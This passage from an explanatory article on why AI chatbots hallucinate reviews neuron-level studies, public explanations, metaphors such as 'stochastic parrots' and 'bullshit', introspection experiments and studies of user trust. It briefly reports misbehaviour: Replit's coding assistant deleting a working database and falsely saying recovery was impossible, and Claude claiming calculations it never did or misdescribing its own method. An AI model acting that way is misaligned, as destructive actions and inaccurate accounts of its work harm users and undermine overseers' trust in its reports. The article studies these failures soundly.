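Detectors that use the model's internal activity or confidence caught errors not driven by association well, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on association-driven errors. When trained to decline, the model learned to decline 82% of the questions behind the first kind of error but only 33% of those behind the second. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal signal mainly indicates whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

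Their sorting method may exaggerate the contrast. It selects errors that depend on the name about as strongly as correct answers do, which makes some internal resemblance between the two inevitable. However, the researchers also found the resemblance with interventions they had not used for sorting. These errors are worrying in practice because people who ask mostly about famous people and places would meet them more often. They made up about 29% of errors for the most popular subjects and about 1% for the least popular.

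### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Other researchers have looked for the signal in individual neurons. In *H-Neurons* (December 2025), Gao and colleagues asked each of six open models the same trivia questions ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the answer itself, and trained a simple classifier to predict errors from as few neurons as possible, which turned out to be fewer than 0.1% of them.

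The table shows how often the classifier was right about new answers, compared with one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. An example of a question about invented things is who makes a medicine that does not exist.

| Model | Trivia, selected neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented things, selected neurons | Invented things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
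| Mistral-Small 24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

The selected neurons outperformed the random ones in every case but one. On invented things, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B did worse than chance.

The over-compliance described earlier appeared when the researchers multiplied these neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. One test question falsely assumed that cats have feathers. Models with amplified neurons were also generally more likely to adopt false information in the prompt. The pattern varied, however. Gemma-3-4B, for example, gave in to objections more often at first and then less often as the researchers increased the factor.

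Gao and colleagues regard guessing at an unknown fact as another form of over-compliance, because the user expects an answer. The test with false information is the weakest evidence for this, because the model is told to answer from the supplied text and is following instructions when it does. Under the *HalluLens* definition, it would be hallucinating if it ignored that text.

The classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models, and post-training had changed the selected neurons relatively little. This suggests that the tendency begins in pretraining, before any training that rewards helpful replies.

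#### The re-examination

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using two Gemma models with 4 billion parameters, one of them specialised in medicine. They could again predict errors from a handful of neurons, with an AUROC ranging from about 0.61 on general web questions to 0.97 on biomedical ones.

The causal effect was small. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the general model's accuracy on trivia by about 2.4 percentage points and the medical model's accuracy on biomedical questions by about 0.9 points. The researchers report that switching off random neurons in the same layers did not reproduce the effect.

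A fall in accuracy is surprising if these neurons cause hallucinations. The scoring counted explicit refusals as wrong, so some of the fall could come from extra abstentions. But amplifying the neurons also lowered accuracy slightly, and the researchers did not check whether the interventions damaged the models' general abilities. They also did not repeat the tests with false premises and harmful instructions, so the evidence for over-compliance still rests on the original study.

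Cavus and colleagues also tested whether these particular neurons were special. Of the 22 neurons selected for the general model across three sets of questions, 19 were highly correlated with neurons outside the selection. A classifier built to use as few neurons as possible will select one from a group that behaves alike and leave out the rest. The selection changed considerably when the researchers resampled the training data, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. They conclude that the signal is real but spread across many neurons rather than confined to the few that the classifier selects.

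### What this changes in the usual explanation

Learning to predict text can lead a model to invent Batkin's sport, but it can also produce a sign that the model is guessing. It produced calibrated probabilities in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, and a signal for unfamiliar names in Gemma. These results from base models contradict what the first explanation is often taken to mean, that a program which predicts likely words has no way to detect a guess.

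On the second explanation, the findings suggest that a gap in the training data does not by itself make a model invent an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently could not recall a paper by Karpathy or by Batson, but it invented one only for Karpathy. Uneven training data can leave out a particular fact and also lead the model to treat a question about it as answerable, because the name in the question appears often.

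Over-compliance is an alternative to the third explanation, that the model misunderstood the question. A model that describes cats' feathers may have misread the question, or it may have gone along with the false premise. Amplifying the neurons changed how often models accepted such questions even though the wording stayed the same, which favours over-compliance in those experiments. Errors like "Chicago" fit neither explanation well and are closer to the TrapQA errors, in which models failed to use facts they could state separately.

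The rival explanation, that training rewards guessing, is strongest for errors that come with a usable internal warning, because different rewards could teach a model to act on it. It is weaker for errors driven by association, since even direct training to decline worked on only a third of those. The frequency of each kind of error in the leading models of late 2026 is unknown. The studies of internal activity used small or older models and mostly short factual questions, and current models differ widely in how often they guess.

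## How the causes are explained to the public

Most chatbot users learn about hallucination from help pages, library guides, lessons and news articles rather than from studies of calibration or a model's internal activity. People who write these explanations have to choose a few causes from a long list.

### Ten explanations compared

Ten such explanations illustrate the range but are too few to show what most people read. Two are long articles by AI companies. Kalai and colleagues summarise their research on guessing in OpenAI's, and Anthropic's describes the company's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The University of Florida's *Why Does AI Hallucinate?* is a library answer page that Peter McKay wrote with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and revised in May 2026. Hi, Bot's *Confident and wrong* is a lesson of about 70 words for children aged 8 to 16. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't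 it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) accompanies a ten-minute video. Digital Watch's *When language models fabricate truth* appears on a website about digital policy.

The other four come from the companies that make chatbots. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* and Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* are help pages for users. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* gives a short warning about its chatbot, Gemini. *An overview of the Gemini app*, by two Google executives, Manyika and Hsiao, describes the product at greater length and was last updated in July 2024.

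In the table, "yes" means the matter is part of the explanation, and "briefly" means it gets only a mention, for example in advice to users.

| Explanation | Likely text | Data | The question | Rewards for guessing | The model's sense of what it knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, article | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, article | Yes | No | No | Briefly | Yes |
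| University of Florida | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Yes | Briefly |
| Hi, Bot | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Naru News | Briefly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Digital Watch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Denies it |
| OpenAI, help page | Yes | Yes | Briefly | No | No |
| Anthropic, help page | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google, help page | No | No | No | No | No |
| Manyika and Hsiao | Yes | Yes | No | No | Briefly |

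Of the ten explanations, only Digital Watch's develops all three of the usual causes: text-pattern generation, training data and misunderstood questions. The first two appear much more often than the third, which only four explanations mention, three of them briefly. Half of the ten mention an incentive to guess, so that idea has spread beyond research papers.

The University of Florida calls this incentive "Digital Yes-Man Syndrome" and traces it to people who give "I don't know" low ratings during post-training. This explanation is plausible, but the research on human feedback described earlier did not test it directly. Anthropic's help page attributes errors to Claude's "attempt to be a helpful assistant", a related cause that resembles over-compliance and has no column in the table.

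A short explanation can be more accurate than a long one. The lesson in Hi, Bot gives only one cause, but it contains no errors. It teaches children that text that fits the pattern of a good answer "usually" overlaps with the truth, so they learn that the same process produces both right and wrong answers.

### Claims that go too far

Digital Watch writes that language models have "no internal model of fact". One of Anthropic's experiments is hard to reconcile with this. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity representing the fact that Dallas is in Texas, then activity representing Austin as the capital of Texas. Replacing the Texas concepts with California ones changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, so the model had used one fact to find another. It would be accurate to say that a model has no separate list of verified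 facts that it automatically checks each sentence against.

Digital Watch also writes of tests, "The more assertive the lie, the better it scores." On most tests a wrong answer gets no points, however assertive, and guessing raises a score only because some guesses are right. Digital Watch lists a lost internet connection as another cause but offers no evidence. A dropped connection might remove earlier messages from the prompt, and the model would then lack information, as it does when an image fails to upload.

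Several explanations describe hallucination as inevitable. The University of Florida says hallucinations "cannot be fully eliminated due to probabilistic design", although a probabilistic system can still decline to answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* attributes the claim to OpenAI, but Kalai and colleagues list "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions. A safer warning would be that the leading chatbots still hallucinate.

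Explanations that name only one cause of hallucination can suggest that fixing it would solve the problem. The NHS's *What are the current limitations of generative AI tools?*, from a library service for British health workers, attributes hallucinations to gaps and errors in the training data. A reader could reasonably conclude that complete and correct data would prevent them, although models also fail to recall facts they have stored. Ece Kamar, a researcher quoted by Microsoft, says more carefully that models tend to hallucinate more about facts that are scarce in the training data, which leaves room for other causes.

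Baylor University Libraries' *What is hallucination (in models like ChatGPT)?* overstates the problem when it says that models lack the reasoning to tell whether their output makes sense. GPT-4 recognized most of its own false claims as false when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately.

The companies' own articles have weak points too. Kalai and colleagues propose a "straightforward fix", which is to penalise confident errors more than uncertainty in the main tests, but nobody has yet shown that this would change how models answer ordinary questions. Anthropic writes that declining to answer is the default "in Claude", although the experiments covered one small model and a limited set of prompts. Naru News handles this better because it repeatedly limits the finding to the AI that Anthropic studied.

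### Autocomplete, exams, parrots and JPEGs

Manyika and Hsiao explain prediction with the phrase "peanut butter and ___". A model learns that "jelly" is a likelier ending than "shoelace", and it may sometimes pick "banana" for variety. The comparison with autocomplete has a literal basis, since Google uses language models to complete sentences in Gmail. It conveys that the model scores possible continuations and that several may be acceptable. But the peanut butter example doesn't show how prediction can produce a false statement, because "banana" isn't a false answer. "Adam Kalai was born on ___" would show this better, because every date fits the sentence but only one is true. The autocomplete comparison also wrongly suggests that modern models consider only the last few words.

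The comparison to an exam student who bluffs explains why the model answers at all, which the comparison to autocomplete does not. Naru News illustrates the incentive to guess with a small simulation. Two programs took a test of 10,000 birthday questions, and both had the answers to 3,000 of them. For the other 7,000, one program guessed a date and the other replied "I don't know". The program that guessed got 3,023 right, which is close to what chance predicts. It scored 23 points more than the other program but gave 6,977 wrong answers.

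A student who bluffs in an exam, however, knows that she is bluffing and wants the marks. A chatbot isn't sitting an exam when it answers a user, and any effect of scoring came earlier, through developers' choices in training. The comparison also implies that a model can always distinguish a guess from a recalled fact. That is doubtful for errors such as naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace, which look much like correct recall inside the model. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this difficulty better with the example of a question in Māori. A model with no ability in Māori can decline to answer, whereas one with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

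The parrot comparison comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means random). They argued that a model combines pieces of language according to how often they occur together, without reference to what they mean. The comparison is a useful reminder that fluent text is not evidence of understanding, and it fits the misconceptions that models pick up from their training text. It fits invented facts less well, because a parrot repeats what it has heard, and no document listed the title that ChatGPT invented for Kalai's dissertation.

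Bender has since put the point more strongly, saying in an article published by Fortune (2023) that when a chatbot's text happens to be correct, "that is by chance". She is right if she means that pretraining has no separate goal of truth. But models answer questions about well-known facts correctly far too often for luck to explain it, and the probabilities they assign can help predict which answers are right. She also expected that as models improved, their remaining errors would concern obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them. The studies of rare facts largely support that prediction, though familiar associations can also cause errors about famous people.

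In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG" of the web. A JPEG saves space by discarding some of an image's detail, which software approximates when it displays the picture. The comparison reflects a model's limited capacity, since a model can't store all its training text word for word and keeps common facts more reliably than rare ones. Its main weakness is the word "blurry", because an invented date looks as precise as a real one. Chiang addressed this by describing a photocopier whose compression method had replaced some numbers on a building plan with other, legible numbers. But compression can't explain why a model invents a birthday for someone whose birthday was never in its training text, or why it produces a stored fact only when the question takes a certain form. The comparison also leaves out a model's option of declining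 to answer.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Nine of the ten explanations use the word "hallucination". Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, traces the word to computer vision, where systems produced visual details that matched nothing real. She also gives the main objection to the term, which is that human hallucinations involve perception, while nothing suggests that a model's false statement corresponds to any experience.

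The metaphor can mislead people about causes. Microsoft's *Why it's important to fact check AI responses* takes it almost literally, saying that models "perceive patterns" in the prompt that are not there. That doesn't describe the invented birthdays, which came from a lack of information. The word can also make errors sound attractive. In the Fortune article, the president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketers, called hallucinations "an added bonus" because they gave customers new ideas. An idea for an advertisement doesn't mislead anyone, so it is not a hallucination in the sense used here.

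The strongest argument for keeping the word "hallucination" is that people know it and can search for it. It also separates plausible falsehoods from other faults, such as a spelling mistake or a program that doesn't run. Willison (2023) argues in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that warning people matters more than finding the most precise term. His word, "lie", is a blunt warning, but it suggests that the program has the true answer and a motive for hiding it. A user who believes that may look for signs of dishonesty instead of checking the facts.

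"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with false accounts that they believe. Anthropic uses the verb "confabulate" for what Claude does after it wrongly treats a question as answerable. The term fits that case well because it suggests filling a gap with something plausible, without intent to deceive. It fits less well when the model misreads a document or miscounts letters, because those errors don't involve missing memory. Like "hallucination", it is a metaphor from the human mind, and fewer people know it.

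#### The case for "bullshit"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

Hicks and colleagues, whose argument Fisher examines, apply the term "bullshit" to ChatGPT. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that if a model has no attitudes, it has no concern for truth, so it produces at least soft bullshit. On this view, the model's true answers are also bullshit, because it produces them in the same way. This corrects the impression that something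 goes wrong inside the model only when an answer is false, but it leaves users without a separate word for the false answers they need to catch.

Fisher objects that something without a mind may not be capable of indifference, or even of saying anything. The wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh", but it isn't asking anyone to be quiet. She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require mental states, under which a model bullshits when it answers a request for facts without first assessing whether the answer is true. By this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to, since developers could add such an assessment.

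Fisher's example is a question about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In October 2023 ChatGPT described the accident in detail, including the photographers and Major's good-natured smile. In November it replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record. Fisher took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. One reply from each month is weak evidence for this, because random sampling can also produce different answers to the same prompt.

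*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that bullshit doesn't require a speaker ("bullshit without bullshitter"). It applies the term to any process that rewards statements for seeming convincing, whether or not they are accurate. This may describe some human ratings, but not the accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, which reward true answers.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure indifference to truth with a "Bullshit Index". It reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback was associated with greater indifference and, in particular, with more statements that were true but misleading. Users might also want a warning about such statements, which the word "hallucination" doesn't cover. But if indifference varies with training, it is not simply a fixed property of programs that predict text.

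Anthropic's experiments also suggest that the label "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense, fits some answers better than others. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, researchers found internal activity representing an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Anthropic compares the second case to Frankfurt's bullshit. Using the word for the first case as well would hide a difference that matters to anyone relying on the answer.

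For a general audience, the best term is probably "hallucination" followed by a plain definition. "Made-up answer" works nearly as well and needs no definition.

### Asking a chatbot why it made something up

Users who catch an error often ask the chatbot to explain it, and the reply tends to begin with an apology. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that people don't expect an apology to track the truth the way they expect an assertion to, so Frankfurt's charge doesn't strictly apply to it. But the explanation that follows the apology is an assertion, and it can be false.

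*Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) describes what happened after Replit's coding assistant deleted a working database. The user, Jason Lemkin, asked whether he could restore an earlier version. The assistant wrongly told him that this was "impossible in this case" and that it had destroyed every version. Google also warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it was trained and how it cites sources, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may make up an answer when someone asks whether it wrote a particular essay.

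When a user asks a chatbot why it invented a book title, it may well reply that it predicts likely words, that its training data have gaps, and that it may have misunderstood the question. Each of these explanations can be true of language models in general. But the model can draw them from the many accounts of hallucination in its training text, without any information about how it produced that title.

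Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the model estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it instead described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

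Claude correctly described a method of arithmetic that gives the right answer, but it wasn't the method Anthropic had observed it using. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it during training. The same could easily happen with hallucinations, since the model learned to explain them from articles and help pages.

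The standard reply is a poor diagnosis of any particular error. GPT-4 invented factors for prime numbers largely because it answered before doing the work, while DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays because it lacked the facts. If a chatbot gives the same three causes for both errors, the user can't tell which one applied. Asking for more detail may only produce a more specific explanation that is no more accurate.

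#### What research on introspection adds

*AI chatbots don't know why they did it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a chatbot remembers only the text it wrote, so its explanation can match its earlier reasoning only by coincidence. This overstates the case, because a model can sometimes infer a likely cause from the conversation, as a reader could. Later experiments also suggest that models have some limited access to their own internal activity.

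*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested this by injecting concepts into Claude models. To obtain a pattern for capital letters, for example, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted its activity on an ordinary prompt. They then added the pattern to the model's activity in a new conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before the pattern had affected its writing in a way that could have revealed the answer.

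With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, the released Claude models never reported a planted concept, so the correct detections were unlikely to be lucky guesses. The researchers caution that the models may have invented other details in their reports, such as how intense the thought felt.

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When they asked about it, the model called the word an accident. If they also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. The written conversation was the same in both cases, so the model must have drawn on something besides the text. The result also shows that researchers can make this kind of self-report false.

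The study requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. A model that recites the three-part explanation may be accurate in a general way, but there is no evidence that its report depends on its internal state. None of the experiments asked a model to explain a hallucination, and the researchers call models' ability to report their internal states "highly unreliable". But the experiments do show that a better answer may be possible in future, and that "only by coincidence" is too strong.

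Until then, asking the chatbot about the false claim is more useful than asking what caused it. It is better to ask in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the reply, and better still to check an independent source.

### A model explanation

The following explanation, of about 120 words, is for a reader with no technical training:

> A chatbot builds its answers from likely pieces of text, using patterns it learned from a huge amount of writing. Its answers are often correct, especially about well-known facts. But the writing it learned from leaves out many facts and contains some errors, and a question may be unclear or include a mistake. The chatbot may then give a false answer that reads just as confidently as a true one. It could say "I don't know" instead, and the program often contains a sign that an answer is a guess, but that sign is unreliable, and training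 may have rewarded guessing. Web search helps but doesn't prevent every error, so it's worth checking anything important in a separate, reliable source.

The explanation mentions correct answers in its second sentence because covering only errors would make every correct answer look like luck. It then describes how the training data and the question can make a false answer more likely. Neither explains why the chatbot answers instead of abstaining, so the text covers abstention next, which most of the help pages leave out.

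The wording matches the strength of the evidence. "Often" is justified because researchers have found internal signs of guessing in many experiments, though some errors occur without those signs. "May have rewarded" is weaker because nobody has shown how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from rewards. The text doesn't say that hallucination is inevitable or that better data will end it.

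The explanation uses no comparison, because correcting any of the common ones would take more words than the comparison saves. It also leaves out bias, meaning one-sided or culturally narrow answers, which is a real problem but often involves no false statement. A teacher could add the word "hallucination" after the fourth sentence so that readers can look it up.

The advice at the end calls for a separate source because a chatbot's assurance about its own answer may be as unreliable as the answer. Experiments can test whether readers follow such advice.

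## What explanations and warnings do to users' trust

Users have ideas about how chatbots work before anyone explains hallucination to them. Much of the recent research on these ideas concerns students. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that students often had an incomplete understanding of hallucination and relied on intuition rather than systematic checking.

Experience affects how people interpret an error. According to *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that people with a computer science background or extensive experience with language models treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, which they found uncanny, and some came to fear AI in general. Explaining what causes these errors might reassure novices, even if it didn't help them spot errors.

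*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) looked for mistaken beliefs in real conversations about programming. Reviewers found at least one possible misconception in 450 of 754 conversations. This rate can't be applied to users in general, because software had selected conversations likely to contain a misconception, and the reviewers could only infer beliefs from what people typed.

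Knowing more about AI may not protect people from overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people using ChatGPT overestimated their own performance, and that those who knew more about AI did so by more than novices.

### How accurate people think the answers are

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers. Each of the 301 US participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants could not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

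In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not judge answers on it significantly better.

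The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People may therefore overestimate the accuracy of current chatbots by quite a different amount.

In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and stated confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that came with only a statement of confidence, a difference that could be due to chance. Wording strongly affected trust, which was lowest when an answer began "I am not sure" and highest when it began "I am sure".

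Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, by analyzing only the ratings where it happened to match. In those ratings, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because no participant used a system whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

Better judgments of the model did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Recognising a doubtful answer doesn't help people much if they don't know a better one and can't look it up.

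People can also do worse with a chatbot than without one. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Access to it cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and willingness to admit ignorance from 44% to 3%. Paying people for good answers raised those figures only to 16% and 8%, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation.

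### Trusting less or judging better

After a warning, people may accept fewer wrong answers simply because they reject more answers of every kind, including right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table shows three possible users.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen no warning | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Trusts less after a warning | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
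| Judges better after a warning | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The user who trusts less avoids 6 false answers but loses 24 correct ones, while the user who judges better avoids 10 false answers and loses only 4 correct ones. A questionnaire about trust might record the same fall for both users, so it can't show whether a warning made people trust less or judge better.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measure the difference with a ratio:

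appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice accepted ÷ share of wrong advice accepted

The ratio is 1 for both the user who has seen no warning and the user who trusts less, but about 2.1 for the user who judges better.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A warning that only lowers trust is therefore most useful when the chatbot is often wrong, and could do more harm than good when it is usually right.

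### Standing disclaimers

Many chatbots display a fixed notice that they can make mistakes. Bo and colleagues tested a similar notice in a randomised experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone first, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

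On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed less of the wrong advice and more of the right advice than people who didn't, and their appropriate reliance ratio was significantly higher. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, and it did not significantly raise the share of logic questions that people got right in the end.

The whole session typically took about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice they see every day, so the benefit might not last.

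Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that disclaimers can even increase trust. In this small study by a high school student, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short texts about finance, medicine and AI. One participant said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information.

Todkar's figures don't establish that this happens generally. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. The average rating was 3.40 out of 5 for a bold disclaimer at the end and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Because people reported being influenced by a disclaimer they hadn't seen, the question is a poor measure of influence. The study also didn't test whether people could tell accurate texts from inaccurate ones.

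Stronger warnings may not work better. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI system that became less accurate over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. However, classifying images is quite different from checking a chatbot's factual claims.

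### Uncertainty stated in the answer

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this in *I'm Not Sure, But*. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

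First-person expressions of uncertainty reduced how often people agreed with the system from 80.9% to 74.8%, and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. People who had no AI answers did about as well, at 74.2%. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also analysed right and wrong answers separately, although they had not planned this in advance. The table shows the share of the system's answers that people accepted, converted from the study's accuracy figures. The conversion works because anyone who agrees with a wrong yes-or-no answer is also wrong.

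| Wording of the doubt | Right answers accepted, without doubt | Right answers accepted, with doubt | Wrong answers accepted, without doubt | Wrong answers accepted, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

With "I'm not sure", acceptance fell by 8 points for wrong answers and 3 for right ones, which suggests users' judgment improved slightly. With the impersonal wording, it fell by 15 points for wrong answers and 12 for right ones, which is closer to a general loss of trust.

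The researchers added the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Any improvement in judgment probably came from extra checking. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported using their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. A system that expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong should help more, because people could check the answers that most needed it.

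Participants who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid the phrase. Most thought the phrase meant that the system couldn't answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was meant to avoid blame or make the system seem more human.

Users may also overestimate how well they understand a system's errors. Participants who saw no expressions of doubt gave themselves about 4 out of 5 for understanding what the answers were based on and when they might be wrong. But they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

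Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used simulated trivia answers, only 4% of people relied on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". Kim and colleagues' participants accepted answers that expressed doubt much more often than people did in this study, perhaps because those answers came with explanations and links. If half of a model's "maybe" answers were right, people who ignored nearly all of them would miss many correct answers.

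Bo and colleagues tried marking doubtful words in red instead. On the logic questions, this made people follow less of the wrong advice, but they also tended to follow less of the right advice. The appropriate reliance ratio did not significantly improve.

### Lessons about why models make mistakes

An explanation of why models hallucinate is different from a chatbot's reasons for a particular answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which a model's reasons increased people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Fewer trials teach people how models work.

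*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) came closest to testing how explaining why models hallucinate affects trust. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained next-token prediction, described ChatGPT's limits with examples of hallucinations, and gave tips for using it. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong.

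Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They accepted 63.2% of the right advice, compared with 80.9%, a statistically significant difference. Their appropriate reliance ratio was therefore slightly lower, at about 1.3 compared with 1.4. The text seems to have made students trust ChatGPT less without helping them judge its advice.

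That conclusion is tentative because the analysis included only 36 students. The researchers had also excluded five who read the longer text in under 30 seconds, which may have made the groups less comparable. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice, but those used simulated AI systems rather than a chatbot.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, these 141 people rated their knowledge of AI higher than the 133 people in a control group did, averaging 55.2 compared with 51.4. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. The materials for both groups discussed AI's limits, so hearing about those limits may have lowered trust whether or not people learned how training works. These results don't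 show whether either group became better at spotting false answers.

A longer lesson with practice produced more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six of them attended a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong, and how to write prompts and evaluate the replies. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to help with six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

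Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts as given, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

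The pupils' behaviour changed, but their stated attitudes to AI, including trust, barely did. This suggests that teaching can improve judgment without making people distrust every answer. However, the school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The practice may also have had more effect than the explanation.

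### Measuring perceived reliability

Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, offer a standard questionnaire for measuring how reliable a chatbot seems to its users. It has ten statements, which people rate from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One positive and one negative statement cover each of five topics:

- factual accuracy
- sources
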